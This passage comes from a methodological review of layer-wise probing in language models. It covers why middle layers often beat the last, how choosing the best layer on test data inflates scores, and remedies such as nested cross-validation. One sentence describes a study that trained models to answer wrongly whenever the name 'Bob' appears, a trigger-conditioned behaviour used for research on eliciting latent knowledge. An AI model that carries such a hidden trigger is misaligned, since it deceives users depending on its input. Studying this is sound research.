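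The learned weights can make the geometry worse. In Pythia-12b, which uses a slightly different normalisation, Macocco and colleagues found that 16 of the 52 unusually large weights applied to the 36 extreme coordinates. The cosine may therefore depend even more on those coordinates when it is computed after normalisation.

The reading point could also explain why scores drop between the second-to-last layer and the last. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compares layers of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on sentence similarity, using prompts that ask the model to sum up a sentence in one word. The last layer consistently scored below the best layer, while the second-to-last was the best or very close to it. If the shift towards the next token were the main cause, the second-to-last layer should score lower too, because Lys and colleagues place that shift much earlier. However, these prompts make the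 next token a summary of the sentence, so the shift towards it should lower scores less.

The standard software for Llama and Qwen2 normalises only the last entry, so comparing it with the second-to-last entry mixes the effect of the last block with the effect of normalisation. Reading the last block's output before normalisation would separate the two effects.

### Middle layers and whole texts

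The best-known evidence against the last layer concerns whole texts. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 English tasks, including classifying, clustering and reranking texts and rating the similarity of two sentences. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of the gain comes from comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer.

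Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise. Their main measure is an entropy that is high when the hidden states of a text spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. This entropy dips in Pythia's middle layers but stays fairly high throughout BERT.

The dip in entropy may reveal little about most of the words, however. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to enormous values at the first token of the text. For example, 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other have an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the first vector grows to length 100, the entropy falls to about 0.1, although the other 99 vectors haven't changed. Entropy also correlates with task scores across Pythia's layers, but two smooth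 curves over the same two dozen layers can easily correlate without one causing the other.

The comparison with image models is more persuasive. In four of them, accuracy rose until the last layer, but in AIM, which predicts the pieces of an image in order, it peaked in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next item causes the peak. But BERT also did better before its last layer, and the image models differ in more than their training task, so this can't be the only cause.

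### Models trained to produce embeddings

If the training task causes the drop, a model trained to give good vectors at its last layer should lose less there. An earlier paper by the same team, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), offers some support. LLM2Vec, a Llama model adapted to produce embeddings, averaged 64.7% on text tasks at its last layer and 66.8% at its best. The gaps were larger for Pythia (49.8% and 53.3%) and Mamba (46.9% and 50.9%). But LLM2Vec had 8 billion parameters, against 410 million for Pythia and 130 million for Mamba, so its smaller loss may have nothing to do with its training.

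Newer embedding models vary in which layer scores highest. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports tests on finding scanned or illustrated documents. The last layer of jina-embeddings-v4 scored 89.40, more than 2.5 points above any earlier layer. Scores for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B were almost flat, with 80.16 at layer 20 and 80.10 at the last layer, 28, while the 8-billion-parameter version peaked at layer 28 of 36. The experiment changed the layer only for the vectors that represent parts of a document. The vector for the whole document always came from the last layer, which would reduce the differences between layers.

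A better test would compare the same network before and after embedding training. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) covers 25 embedding models and six ordinary language models on the same 30 sets of texts, but it uses the benchmark scores to measure quality only for the embedding models.

For single words, embedding training may not help. Two of Tikhomirova and Wulff's encoders, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, are embedding models. Their last layers scored .03 and .07 below their best layers in raw R², a bigger drop than in BERT and RoBERTa, which aren't embedding models. Embedding training optimizes the vector for the whole text, so each word's last hidden state may come to reflect the surrounding text more than the word itself.

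## Why choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its score

To find the best layer, researchers often score every layer on the test words and report the highest result. The score of this test-selected layer tends to be too high, even if no probe saw the test words during training. Each layer's score depends partly on which words happen to be in the test set, and the top layer is often one that scores better on those words than it would on others, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

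### From two layers to many

Write the measured score of layer ℓ as

S_ℓ = T_ℓ + e_ℓ

where T_ℓ is the score its probe would get on an unlimited supply of new words, and e_ℓ is the error that comes from testing on a limited sample. For a layer fixed in advance, the errors average out to zero over many test sets. The errors of the winning layer don't. Suppose two layers both have a true score of .50. On one test set they score .52 and .49, and on another .48 and .51. Each layer averages .50, but the higher score averages .515.

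The exact size of the effect is easiest to see with two layers, because

max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first term averages zero, so the expected inflation is half the average distance between the two errors. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, calculates this for independent, normally distributed errors. If both have standard error s, the inflation is s/√π, or about .56s. If the errors have a positive correlation r, they are closer together on average, and the inflation falls to .56s√(1 − r).

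For more layers, one can use a decomposition from Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*. It splits each error into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

e_ℓ = s(√r · u + √(1 − r) · z_ℓ)

Here u and all the z_ℓ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part u moves every layer up or down together, so it has no influence on which layer wins, and it averages zero. That leaves

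expected inflation = c(L) · s · √(1 − r)

where c(L) is the expected value of the largest of L standard normal draws. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.63 for 12 layers and 1.97 for 25. For 40 layers, just beyond the end of that table, the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives 2.16.

The formula assumes that all L layers are equally good, that their errors are normally distributed with the same s, and that every pair of layers has the same r. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real layers. For instance, neighbouring layers surely have more similar errors than distant ones.

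### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Take a model with 25 layers, counting the embedding, each with a true R² of .50, and suppose the errors of any two layers correlate at .9. The standard error of R² on n test words is roughly

s ≈ 2√R² (1 − R²)/√n

which simplifies a formula discussed in SAS's *The distribution of the R-square statistic* (2024). With 400 test words, s is about .035, and the expected inflation is

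1.97 × .035 × √.1 ≈ .022

With 4,000 words, s falls to .011 and the inflation to .007. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Layers | 400 words, r = .5 | 400 words, r = .9 | 400 words, r = .99 | 4,000 words, r = .5 | 4,000 words, r = .9 | 4,000 words, r = .99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .040 | .018 | .006 | .013 | .006 | .002 |
| 25 | .049 | .022 | .007 | .016 | .007 | .002 |
| 40 | .054 | .024 | .008 | .017 | .008 | .002 |

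The correlation between layers' scores affects the inflation far more than the number of layers does, but few papers report it. Anyone with the probes' predictions could estimate it by drawing many random samples of the test words, rescoring every layer on each sample and correlating the scores between layers.

The standard error is approximate. SAS ran simulations with 100 observations and found that the distribution of R² was close to normal near .50 but skewed near 0 and 1. The formula also treats each trained probe as fixed, although a new set of training words would change the scores. The inflation should be smaller for a property that a probe predicts very well, since s at an R² of .80 is half its value at .50.

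### Test size, shared errors and clear peaks

Quadrupling the number of test words halves the inflation, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Other things being equal, the inflation is therefore about four times as large in a study of 300 rated words as in one of 5,000.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) show the effect of correlated errors in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They ran one language model in eight configurations, with different prompts and settings, on a large set of exam questions, then simulated picking the best configuration using only 64 questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy averaged 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the gap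 averaged 18.87 points.

Much of that difference arises because eight questions give a noisier score than 64. The average size of the largest error was 5.15 points with shared questions and 24.07 with separate ones, a ratio of about 4.7. The smaller samples account for a factor of about 2.8. By the formula above, the remaining factor of 1.65 implies a correlation of about .6 between configurations. The correlation is probably higher between layers of one network, because each layer's vector contains most of the one before it, but only if every layer is tested on the same words. If a script draws a new random test set for each layer, r drops to about zero, and the inflation in the 400-word example rises from .022 to .069.

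A clear peak reduces the inflation because luck seldom changes the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options with independent errors:

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .85 | 33% |
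| 1 | .54 | 73% |
| 2 | .21 | 92% |
| 3 | .07 | 98% |

For layers, leads should be measured in units of s√(1 − r), since shared errors don't affect the ranking. This unit is .011 in the 400-word example, so the score of a layer that leads the others by .03 should have little inflation. With 4,000 words, a lead of .01 would be enough. These are rough guides, because there are more competitors for the top score among 25 layers than among three options.

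The inflation is largest when the profile is flat, meaning that all layers have the same true score. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña prove that true differences between the candidates can only reduce the amount by which the highest score is expected to exceed the best true score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also warns that the bias is especially large when there are many close competitors. Word norms often produce nearly flat profiles, such as the broad plateaus that Tikhomirova and Wulff found. Layers far below the plateau have no realistic chance of scoring highest, so L should count only the layers that plausibly could. If ten of the 25 layers tie and the others are clearly worse, c(L) is 1.54 and the inflation in the 400-word example is .017.

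The assumption of normal errors also tends to overstate the inflation in very small tests. Viakhirev and colleagues found that, with 16 questions in total, simulated inflation was typically .60 times what a normal model predicted. With 1,024 questions, it was typically .96 times the prediction. They studied accuracy, not R², but a few hundred test words are probably enough for the formula to be a fair guide.

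### The best layer can't lose to the last

The last layer is one of the candidates for the best layer, so on the same test data

max S_ℓ − S_L ≥ 0

whatever the true scores are. In the worked example, the last layer averages .50 and the best layer .522, so a paper would on average report an advantage of .022 for the best layer although all the layers are equally good. The advantage would be positive in 24 out of 25 studies, and zero in the one where the last layer happened to win. Ten papers that all find the best layer ahead of the last therefore don't add up to much evidence unless the gaps are large.

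An intermediate layer's lead over the output can disappear when the layer is chosen on data other than the test data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on brain recordings, compared the best stage of each network with its output in 36 cases. In nine of them, the chosen stage beat the output when it was selected on the test data but trailed by more than .01 when it was selected on separate validation data. In one case, a lead of .006 became a deficit of .139. An intermediate stage kept its lead in 11 cases, so selecting on the test data doesn't make every such finding false.

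How often the last layer scores highest should also be compared with chance. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the last layer was never the best for detecting bias in the 12-block versions of GPT-2 and BERT, across eight combinations of model and type of bias. If all 13 layers were equally good and the eight cases were independent, there would still be a 53% chance, (12/13)⁸, that the last layer was never the best. The best layer's advantage ranged from 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. With a few hundred test items, choosing the best layer on the test data could produce the smaller gains by itself, but it is very unlikely to produce the largest.

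Tikhomirova and Wulff's evidence is more robust. In their decoder models, the best layer beat the last by .04 to .08 in raw R², several times the .007 in the 4,000-word example. The leads of .01 to .02 in BERT and RoBERTa leave less room for error.

The best layer's score is too high by c(L)s√(1 − r) and the worst layer's is too low by the same amount, so the gap between them is inflated by twice that. With 400 words, 25 equally good layers would show a gap of about .044, which could easily be mistaken for a real peak on a plot with a narrow vertical axis.

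### More layers and separate layers for each property

A deeper model has more layers to choose from, so it has more chances of a high score by luck. BERT-base has 13 layers, counting the embedding, and a 64-block decoder has 65. Under the assumptions of the 400-word example, the inflation is .018 for BERT-base and .026 for the decoder, so the decoder gains .008 just from having more layers. This small gain may be even smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers in a very deep network can be so alike that an extra layer adds little chance of a higher score. One precaution is to compare the same number of layers in every model. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) first probed every fourth layer, then switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in each model, and found that inflation mostly didn't increase with depth.

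Static word vectors such as GloVe's have no layers to choose from, so they get only one score. With a transformer, choices other than the layer add more candidates. A researcher who tries 25 layers with each of three extraction methods reports the best of 75 scores. Scores from an added extraction method may also be less correlated with the rest than scores from an added layer, since presenting a word differently changes its vector at every layer.

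Choosing a separate best layer for each property inflates the score each time. In the worked example, each of 58 properties would have an expected inflation of .022, and so would their average. Averaging makes the result look more precise because the random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove the inflation, which is positive for every property. The best layers could then appear significantly better than the last layer in a test across properties, even when all the layers are equally good.

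Averaging the properties first and then choosing one layer for all of them is much safer. If the properties' errors were independent, averaging would cut s by a factor of √58, and the inflation would fall from .022 to about .003. The real reduction would be smaller, because probes for different properties share many test words. Tikhomirova and Wulff's best-layer scores probably come from averaged profiles, so they should be less inflated.

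Choosing the best layer separately for each property can also make the apparent peaks fall at different layers by chance. If the true scores for valence and concreteness are the same at every layer, errors in the measured scores may still put one peak at layer 7 and the other at layer 16. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network represents concreteness later than valence.

### Why cross-validation isn't enough

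Five-fold cross-validation, which Tikhomirova and Wulff use, tests each probe only on the fifth of the words it didn't train on. The average over the five folds is a fair score for any layer chosen in advance. But if a researcher compares the averages of 25 layers and reports the highest, that score is inflated, because the same words were used both to choose the layer and to score it.

Cross-validation reduces the inflation because it tests on all the words instead of a fifth of them. With 400 words, picking the best layer on a single fold of 80 would inflate its score by about .047, compared with .022 for the average of all five folds. Repeating the procedure with new random splits averages out the chance effects of how words are assigned to folds, but not those of which words are in the dataset or how people rated them, since these stay the same.

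The best-known demonstration comes from genetics, where researchers try to classify patients by the activity of thousands of genes. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least 1,000 datasets of random numbers. Each had 40 samples, split evenly between two classes, with 6,000 measurements per sample. There was no real difference between the classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error on new samples.

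They then tuned two kinds of classifier on each dataset and kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. One was shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the more similar average and has one setting to tune. The other was a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary and had two settings to tune. With the chosen settings, the cross-validated error of shrunken centroids was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For support vector machines, the figure is 38% in the abstract but 22.2% in the results table. On 20,000 new samples, both classifiers were wrong half the time.

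The average cross-validated error was 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for support vector machines, so both appeared to beat chance, by 12.2 and 8.3 points. With only 40 samples, an error rate has a standard error of about 8 points even in the simplest case, so these biases are roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors. Biases this large are unlikely in a probing study with thousands of words, but choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its score in the same way as choosing the best tuning settings did here.

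Varma and Simon also give a simple argument for why this must happen. If K settings are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that at least one estimate is too flattering is

1 − (1/2)^K

For 25 settings, this probability is practically 1. But the formula requires independent estimates, and the scores of layers tested on the same words aren't independent. With a correlation of .9, the highest score among 25 equally good layers would exceed that layer's true score only about 74% of the time. So a particular best-layer score may be too low, even though such scores are too high on average. Cross-validation also slightly lowers scores because each probe trains on only part of the data, and this can offset some of the inflation.

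### Variance, not bias, decides the winner

An error that lowers every layer's score equally doesn't change which layer wins. For example, if the probes have too few training words and every layer scores .03 too low, the best layer still scores highest. Errors that vary by layer and by sample can change the winner. For this reason, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance matters at least as much as a lack of bias when researchers use a score to choose between models.

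They tuned a non-linear relative of ridge regression on artificial data with a computable true error. With validation sets of 64 examples, the chosen settings varied widely, and some of the resulting classifiers fitted the training data much too closely or too loosely. With 256 examples, the choices clustered around the true optimum. Choosing by a noisy score therefore makes the winner look better than it is and can also pick a poor winner. The second problem is minor when the layers are nearly equally good. In the exam-question simulation with 64 shared questions, the winner's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below the best available.

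Cawley and Talbot also tested a shortcut that probing studies could easily take. They chose the settings once, using all the data, and then ran a fresh 10-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. The probing equivalent is to find the best layer in a preliminary run and then cross-validate that layer alone on the same words. On all 13 benchmarks, the shortcut gave a lower error estimate than choosing the settings again within each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and exceeded twice its standard error on 11 benchmarks, even though they tuned only two settings.

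Choosing the best layer on the test data may inflate some models' scores more than others', which would distort comparisons between them. Cawley and Talbot found this effect with a similar shortcut, in which they chose settings on the first five versions of each dataset and used the medians for all the versions. On five of the 13 benchmarks, this raised the scores of one kind of classifier significantly more than those of another. In further tests, the advantage was greatest where the selection score was noisiest.

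The same could happen with word norms if one model's layer scores are noisier than another's. Selectivity may add to the noise because it subtracts the shuffled score from the true score, and both are estimates. If their errors are independent, the error variances add, so the best layer's selectivity could be more inflated than its raw R². Averaging the shuffled score over many shuffles would remove most of the extra noise.

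## How large the inflation is and how to choose a layer without it

Four studies from 2026 measured selection inflation directly by comparing the best layer's score with the score of a layer chosen on other data. The second score was lower by anywhere from almost nothing to .267. None of the four is about word meaning, but one covers spelling and resembles a study of word norms in size and method.

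### Four measurements

The largest losses come from *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026). People in a brain scanner thought of unusual uses for objects such as a kite, and about two dozen language models received the same instructions. At each layer, the team checked whether objects with similar vectors also produced similar brain activity, and they used the highest-scoring layer's result as the model's score. To measure the inflation, they divided the people into five groups, chose the layer using four groups and scored it on the fifth, then averaged the results over 20 divisions.

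*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* chose each network's layer on a validation set and recorded how far that layer's test score fell below the highest. *Character Information in Language Models* trained linear probes on 16 models to recover properties such as a word's last letter. It used three folds and chose the layer for each fold by the layer's average score on the other two. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect false answers and compared ordinary cross-validation with nested cross-validation, which reselects the layers within each training set.

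| Study | Score | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Similarity to brain activity | 162 people, about 23 objects each | median .13, range .007 to .267 |
| *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* | AUROC or accuracy | 159 to 2,600 test recordings of five seconds | mean .034, up to .191 |
| *Character Information in Language Models* | Accuracy | about 800 examples per task | .001 to .019, averaged by task |
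| Lee and colleagues | AUROC | 4,135 to 20,000 examples | at most .010 |

The last row is the weakest evidence. Lee and colleagues average the predictions of the five best layers, which depends less on luck than picking one. They also say their standard procedure already chooses layers within the training folds. If so, the .010 difference may mostly reflect how much training data each probe had.

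The other losses combine two effects. If T_best is the best layer's true score and T_chosen the true score of the layer chosen on other data, then on average

loss = (max S_ℓ − T_best) + (T_best − T_chosen)

The first part is the winner's curse. The second is the loss from choosing a worse layer because the data are noisy, which is zero when all layers are equally good but can be large. In the EEG case where a lead of .006 over the output became a deficit of .139, most of the drop presumably came from choosing a poor layer rather than from an inflated maximum.

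### Why the losses differ

Test size explains much of the spread. The EEG loss, averaged by dataset, is .075 with 159 test recordings, .016 with 1,152 and .011 with 2,600. The comparison is rough because the middle figure is in accuracy and the others are in AUROC. Going from 159 to 2,600 independent recordings should divide the loss by about four, but it fell almost sevenfold. The 159 recordings came from only four people, and recordings of the same person are alike, so they amount to fewer than 159 independent recordings. A word list that includes "walk", "walks" and "walking" has a milder form of the same problem.

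The brain-scan scores were much noisier. With 23 objects, each person contributes only 253 pairs to compare. The team also divided each score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible given the noise in the scans. If the ceiling is .2, an error of .02 becomes .10. A loss of .13 on this scale is therefore not comparable to a loss of .13 in R². As a share of the original score, the median loss was 33%.

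The inflation also depends on the shape of the layer profile. Qwen2.5-72B had a clear peak, and its score only fell from .565 to .557 when the layer was chosen using other people's data. Gemma-3-270M fell from .278 to .011, so nearly all of its apparent similarity to the brain was luck. Across models, the drop in score correlated at −.81 with the corrected score. Some of that correlation is built in, because the drop is the original score minus the corrected one. But one would also expect this pattern if luck mostly determines which layer scores highest in a flat profile.

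Ismayilzada and colleagues found that models with more layers tended to lose less, with a correlation of −.48 between the loss and the number of layers. In the flat-profile formula, going from 12 to 40 layers raises the inflation by only about a third, and the deeper models here were also larger and had clearer peaks. The correction also barely changed the main comparison between models, as the correlation between a model's size and its score was .55 before it and .56 after.

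The EEG study is less reassuring, because its average loss was .047 for pretrained networks but .021 for networks with random weights. Choosing layers on the test data instead of the validation data would therefore have increased the apparent benefit of pretraining by about .026.

The character study is the best guide for word norms. For 12 equally good layers, 800 examples and errors that correlate at .9 between layers, the formula predicts an inflation of about .005 to .009, depending on the accuracy. The measured range of .001 to .019 is centred near those values. This suggests that the formula gives the right order of magnitude for probes on words, though it doesn't confirm the assumed correlation.

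### Choosing the layer on separate words

The simplest remedy is a validation split. The researcher trains a probe for every layer on one part of the words, picks the layer that scores highest on a second part, and scores only that layer on a third part.

Setting words aside for a final test makes the score less precise. If 400 rated words are split 60/20/20, only 80 remain for the final test, and the standard error of an R² of .50 rises from .035 to .079. That is a large loss of precision for removing an inflation of about .022. In a single study, the inflated score from all 400 words would often be closer to the truth. But inflated scores tend to err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out across properties or papers. With 4,000 words, the final test has 800, and the standard error is a more tolerable .025.

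A small validation set can also make the choice of layer unstable. In the EEG study, two runs of the same comparison had nearly tied validation scores and selected different layers. Pretraining appeared to add .011 in one run and .104 in the other.

Nested cross-validation avoids most of this waste because every word takes a turn in the test set:

1. Divide the words into five outer folds and set one aside.
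2. Cross-validate a probe at every layer, using only the other four folds.
3. Pick the layer and the ridge penalty with the best score.
4. Train a probe with those settings on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

The chosen layer may differ from fold to fold. The average score then measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and using it. Reporting how often each layer was chosen is also useful, because if the choices are spread across many layers, the data can't identify the best one, even if the average score is reliable.

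The main drawback is computing time. With 25 layers and five inner folds, this takes 625 inner probes and five final ones for each penalty tried, instead of 125. The network only has to process the text once. Lee and colleagues report that cross-validating every layer of a model with about 7 billion parameters took around 30 seconds on one GPU with 5,000 examples.

Many studies of word norms could do this with almost no extra computation. Tikhomirova and Wulff already ran an inner cross-validation at every layer to choose the ridge penalty. They could do it without new probes by saving those inner scores, using them to pick a layer for each outer fold, and looking up that layer's existing test score.

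*Character Information in Language Models* uses a shortcut that takes even less computation, choosing each fold's layer by the scores on the other folds. This leaks a little information, as the team acknowledges, because the probes that produce those scores were trained partly on the words in the current fold. The leak is probably harmless with hundreds of words, but full nesting is safer with fewer.

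### What counts as other data

Choosing a layer on separate data helps only if chance doesn't favor the same layer in those data. Ismayilzada and colleagues chose layers using other people's data, but everyone saw objects from the same set of 46. A layer that happens to suit those objects keeps its advantage, so the true inflation could be larger than 33%.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict where a language model makes errors. Carmichael used one random seed to shortlist layers, and seven others to choose from the shortlist and compute the reported score. But a new seed changes only the probe's starting weights. In GPT-2, the scores of probes with different seeds had an average correlation of .993, so the seeds practically repeated the same measurement. New seeds remove luck in training the probe but not in the choice of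 text, which Carmichael checked separately on a test split. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so there is no seed to vary when it is used to predict word norms.

Leaks are harder to notice when a study tests whether a probe transfers to new data. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one dataset to detect unanswerable questions and tested them on others, having set a criterion for poor transfer in advance. When they chose the layer with the best average within-dataset performance across all four datasets, probes for four of six models transferred poorly. This rose to all six when they chose the layer using only the training dataset. Labels from the target datasets had evidently helped to find layers where transfer looked better.

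For word norms, it is safest to hold out each word together with its close relatives. A second set of valence ratings for the same words is not enough, even from different raters, because a layer that happens to suit those words would still have an advantage.

### Depths fixed in advance

A layer chosen before looking at any scores has no selection inflation. It also needs no validation data and only one probe. The price is that another layer may be better. Lee and colleagues give a useful comparison, averaged over three models and three datasets:

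| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | .910 |
| Middle | .941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | .934 |
| Last | .918 |
| Random | .918 |
| Best | .952 |

The middle layer scores .011 below the best layer, and the gap is slightly smaller after allowing for inflation in the best score. The last layer does no better than a random one. These figures are for false answers, but the broad plateaus that Tikhomirova and Wulff found suggest a similar pattern.

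A depth that works well in one setting may work badly in another. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that the best layer was most often around 15% to 25% of the way up when they used the last token's vector, and in the last 15% of the network when they averaged over all the tokens. A fixed depth should therefore come from work with a similar extraction method. It should also be chosen before seeing how each layer performs. If a researcher looks at all the layers, notices that layer 12 does well and then calls it "the middle layer", the result is still inflated.

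Another option is to combine several layers. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of probes on the five layers with the best cross-validation scores and got .954, slightly more than the best single layer. Using three or seven layers changed the result by at most .002. The average of all layers scored .944. The disadvantage of averaging is that the result doesn't describe any particular layer.

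### The earliest informative layer

The highest validation score is not the only possible criterion. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, take the earliest layer that has at least 95% of the best layer's margin above chance:

AUROC(ℓ) − .5 ≥ .95 × (max AUROC − .5)

All these scores come from validation data. If no layer qualifies, which can happen only when none beats chance, they use the middle layer.

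They had trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and wanted probes that would still identify the right answer. They preferred earlier layers because probes on middle layers carried over to the "Bob" prompts more reliably than probes on later layers.

For word norms, chance corresponds to an R² of 0, so the rule becomes R²(ℓ) ≥ .95 × max R². In the invented five-layer models from earlier, model A's best score is .62 and its threshold is .589, so the rule picks layer 3, which is also the best-scoring layer. Model B's best score is .54 and its threshold is .513, so the rule picks layer 2, which scores .52.

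The rule gives up as much as 5% of the best validation score. At an R² of .55, that is up to .028, which is more than the likely inflation in a study with thousands of words. The rule is therefore a poor choice for someone who only wants an accurate best score. It makes more sense when early layers have some other advantage, such as better transfer. Because the rule always picks the earliest layer on a plateau, its choice isn't evidence that a property appears early.

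The 95% rule doesn't remove inflation by itself, either. It still favours layers that crossed the threshold by chance if it is applied to test scores. The chosen layer needs to be tested on new data, just as the highest-scoring one does.

### Testing the highest score

A permutation test can show whether the best score is higher than luck would produce. The researcher shuffles the ratings among the words, retrains the probes for all the layers on the same shuffled ratings, and records only the highest score. After N shuffles,

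p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one) / (N + 1)

The comparison is fair because the real and shuffled maxima come from the same number of layers. Using the same shuffle for every layer also preserves most of the similarity between neighbouring layers. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is .002, so a study needs thousands to report a much smaller one.

The word vectors stay the same when the probes are retrained on shuffled ratings. For a given penalty, ridge regression can therefore reuse most of its computation across thousands of retrainings and process many shuffled lists at once.

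For most word norms, this test answers too easy a question. An R² of .50 on thousands of words is obviously not luck. It is more useful to ask whether any layer beats the last one, L. For each test word i, the researcher computes how much smaller the squared error is at layer ℓ:

d_i(ℓ) = (y_i − ŷ_i(L))² − (y_i − ŷ_i(ℓ))²

The observed result is the highest average of d_i(ℓ) in any layer. The test then flips the sign of d_i(ℓ) for a random half of the words, using the same flips for every layer, and finds the highest average again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a lead the best layer would get by chance if it were no better than the last layer. The probes don't need to be retrained. The test treats the trained probes as fixed and the words as independent, so its p-values are somewhat too small.

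A cruder alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each layer's p-value by the number of layers. Kamiński and colleagues used it to check that even their weakest main result was not just due to choosing the best layer. The correction takes almost no computation, but it is too strict when the layers' errors are similar, as they usually are within one network.

None of these tests corrects the score. A best layer can be significantly better than the last and still have an inflated lead.

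### Showing the whole curve

Publishing the score at every layer takes only extra space, and it lets readers choose a layer by their own rule. It also shows whether the best layer scores well above the others or only slightly. Kamiński and colleagues set a good example by labelling one set of best-layer results as an optimistic upper bound.

The usual error bars can be misleading for comparing layers. With 400 words, each layer's 95% interval is about ±.07, so the intervals will overlap almost everywhere. But most of that uncertainty moves all the layers up or down together. If their errors correlate at .9, the interval for the difference between two layers is only ±.03. A curve should therefore show intervals for each layer's difference from a reference layer, such as the last.

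Bootstrapping provides these intervals with little computation. The researcher draws many random samples of the test words, with replacement, and rescores every layer's existing predictions on each sample. The same samples also give the correlation between layers' scores and how often each layer scores highest. Because the best layer is chosen after seeing the scores, the intervals have to be wide enough to cover all the layers at once.

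A peak is easier to interpret next to the curve of an untrained network with the same architecture. In the EEG study, one network's best layer beat its output by .202 even after validation. With random weights, the lead was still .183, so very little of it came from training.

Besides the curve, readers need to know how many layers and extraction methods the researcher tried, which data they used to choose among them, and whether they set the rule for choosing before or after seeing the results. The character study's team also committed in advance to restating its early results if the inflation exceeded .03 and grew with depth. The inflation did not meet both conditions, so the early results stood.

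### An estimate for the 58 word properties

The flat-profile formula gives a rough idea of the inflation in Tikhomirova and Wulff's test-selected scores. The following figures are estimates, not measurements.

Their ten random sets of 4,000 words together cover nearly all the words available for a property, of which there are between 4,600 and 9,966. The standard error of an R² of .50 is then .007 to .010. The models have 25 to 65 layers, counting the embedding. If all the layers were equally good, the inflation would be:

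| Correlation of errors between layers | Best layer picked for each property | One layer picked for all 58 |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .010 to .017 | .006 to .010 |
| .9 | .004 to .008 | .002 to .004 |
| .99 | .001 to .002 | about .001 |

The last column is based on an assumed correlation of .3 between errors for different properties, since the properties share many test words. It is more relevant because the published best scores are probably the peaks of averaged profiles. The real profiles aren't flat, which lowers the inflation further, but the extra noise in selectivity raises it slightly.

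The inflation is therefore most likely a few thousandths, which would barely change scores printed to two decimals. It is far too small to explain the best layer's lead over the last layer in the decoders, but it could make up a noticeable share of the smaller lead in BERT and RoBERTa.

Which layer is best is less certain than its score. With a correlation of .9, differences of about .003 between layers are within the noise for a single property, and many layers may be that close when scores level off across a wide range of layers.

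## Where word senses and semantic content peak in recent models

A word norm such as concreteness describes the word in general, so a vector can score well on it without using the sentence. Telling two senses of "bank" apart requires context. Recent studies place the best layer for this task anywhere from a quarter of the way up the network to the last layer. Much of that variation depends on which token's vector a team uses and how it scores the result.

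### The Word-in-Context task

The Word-in-Context (WiC) task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The answer is no for "We sat on the bank of the river" and "The bank refused the loan", but yes for "The bank refused the loan" and "He owes the bank money". Random guessing is right 50% of the time, and people are right about 80% of the time.

Layer 0 is almost no use for WiC, unlike for word norms. If the word has the same form in both sentences, its two layer-0 embeddings are identical apart from any position vector. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to study words such as "current", which has different senses in physics, banking and oceanography. Any separation that appears above layer 0 must come from the context, but it may reflect the sentences' differences in topic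 and grammar rather than the word's sense.

### Llama 2 and the words that come later

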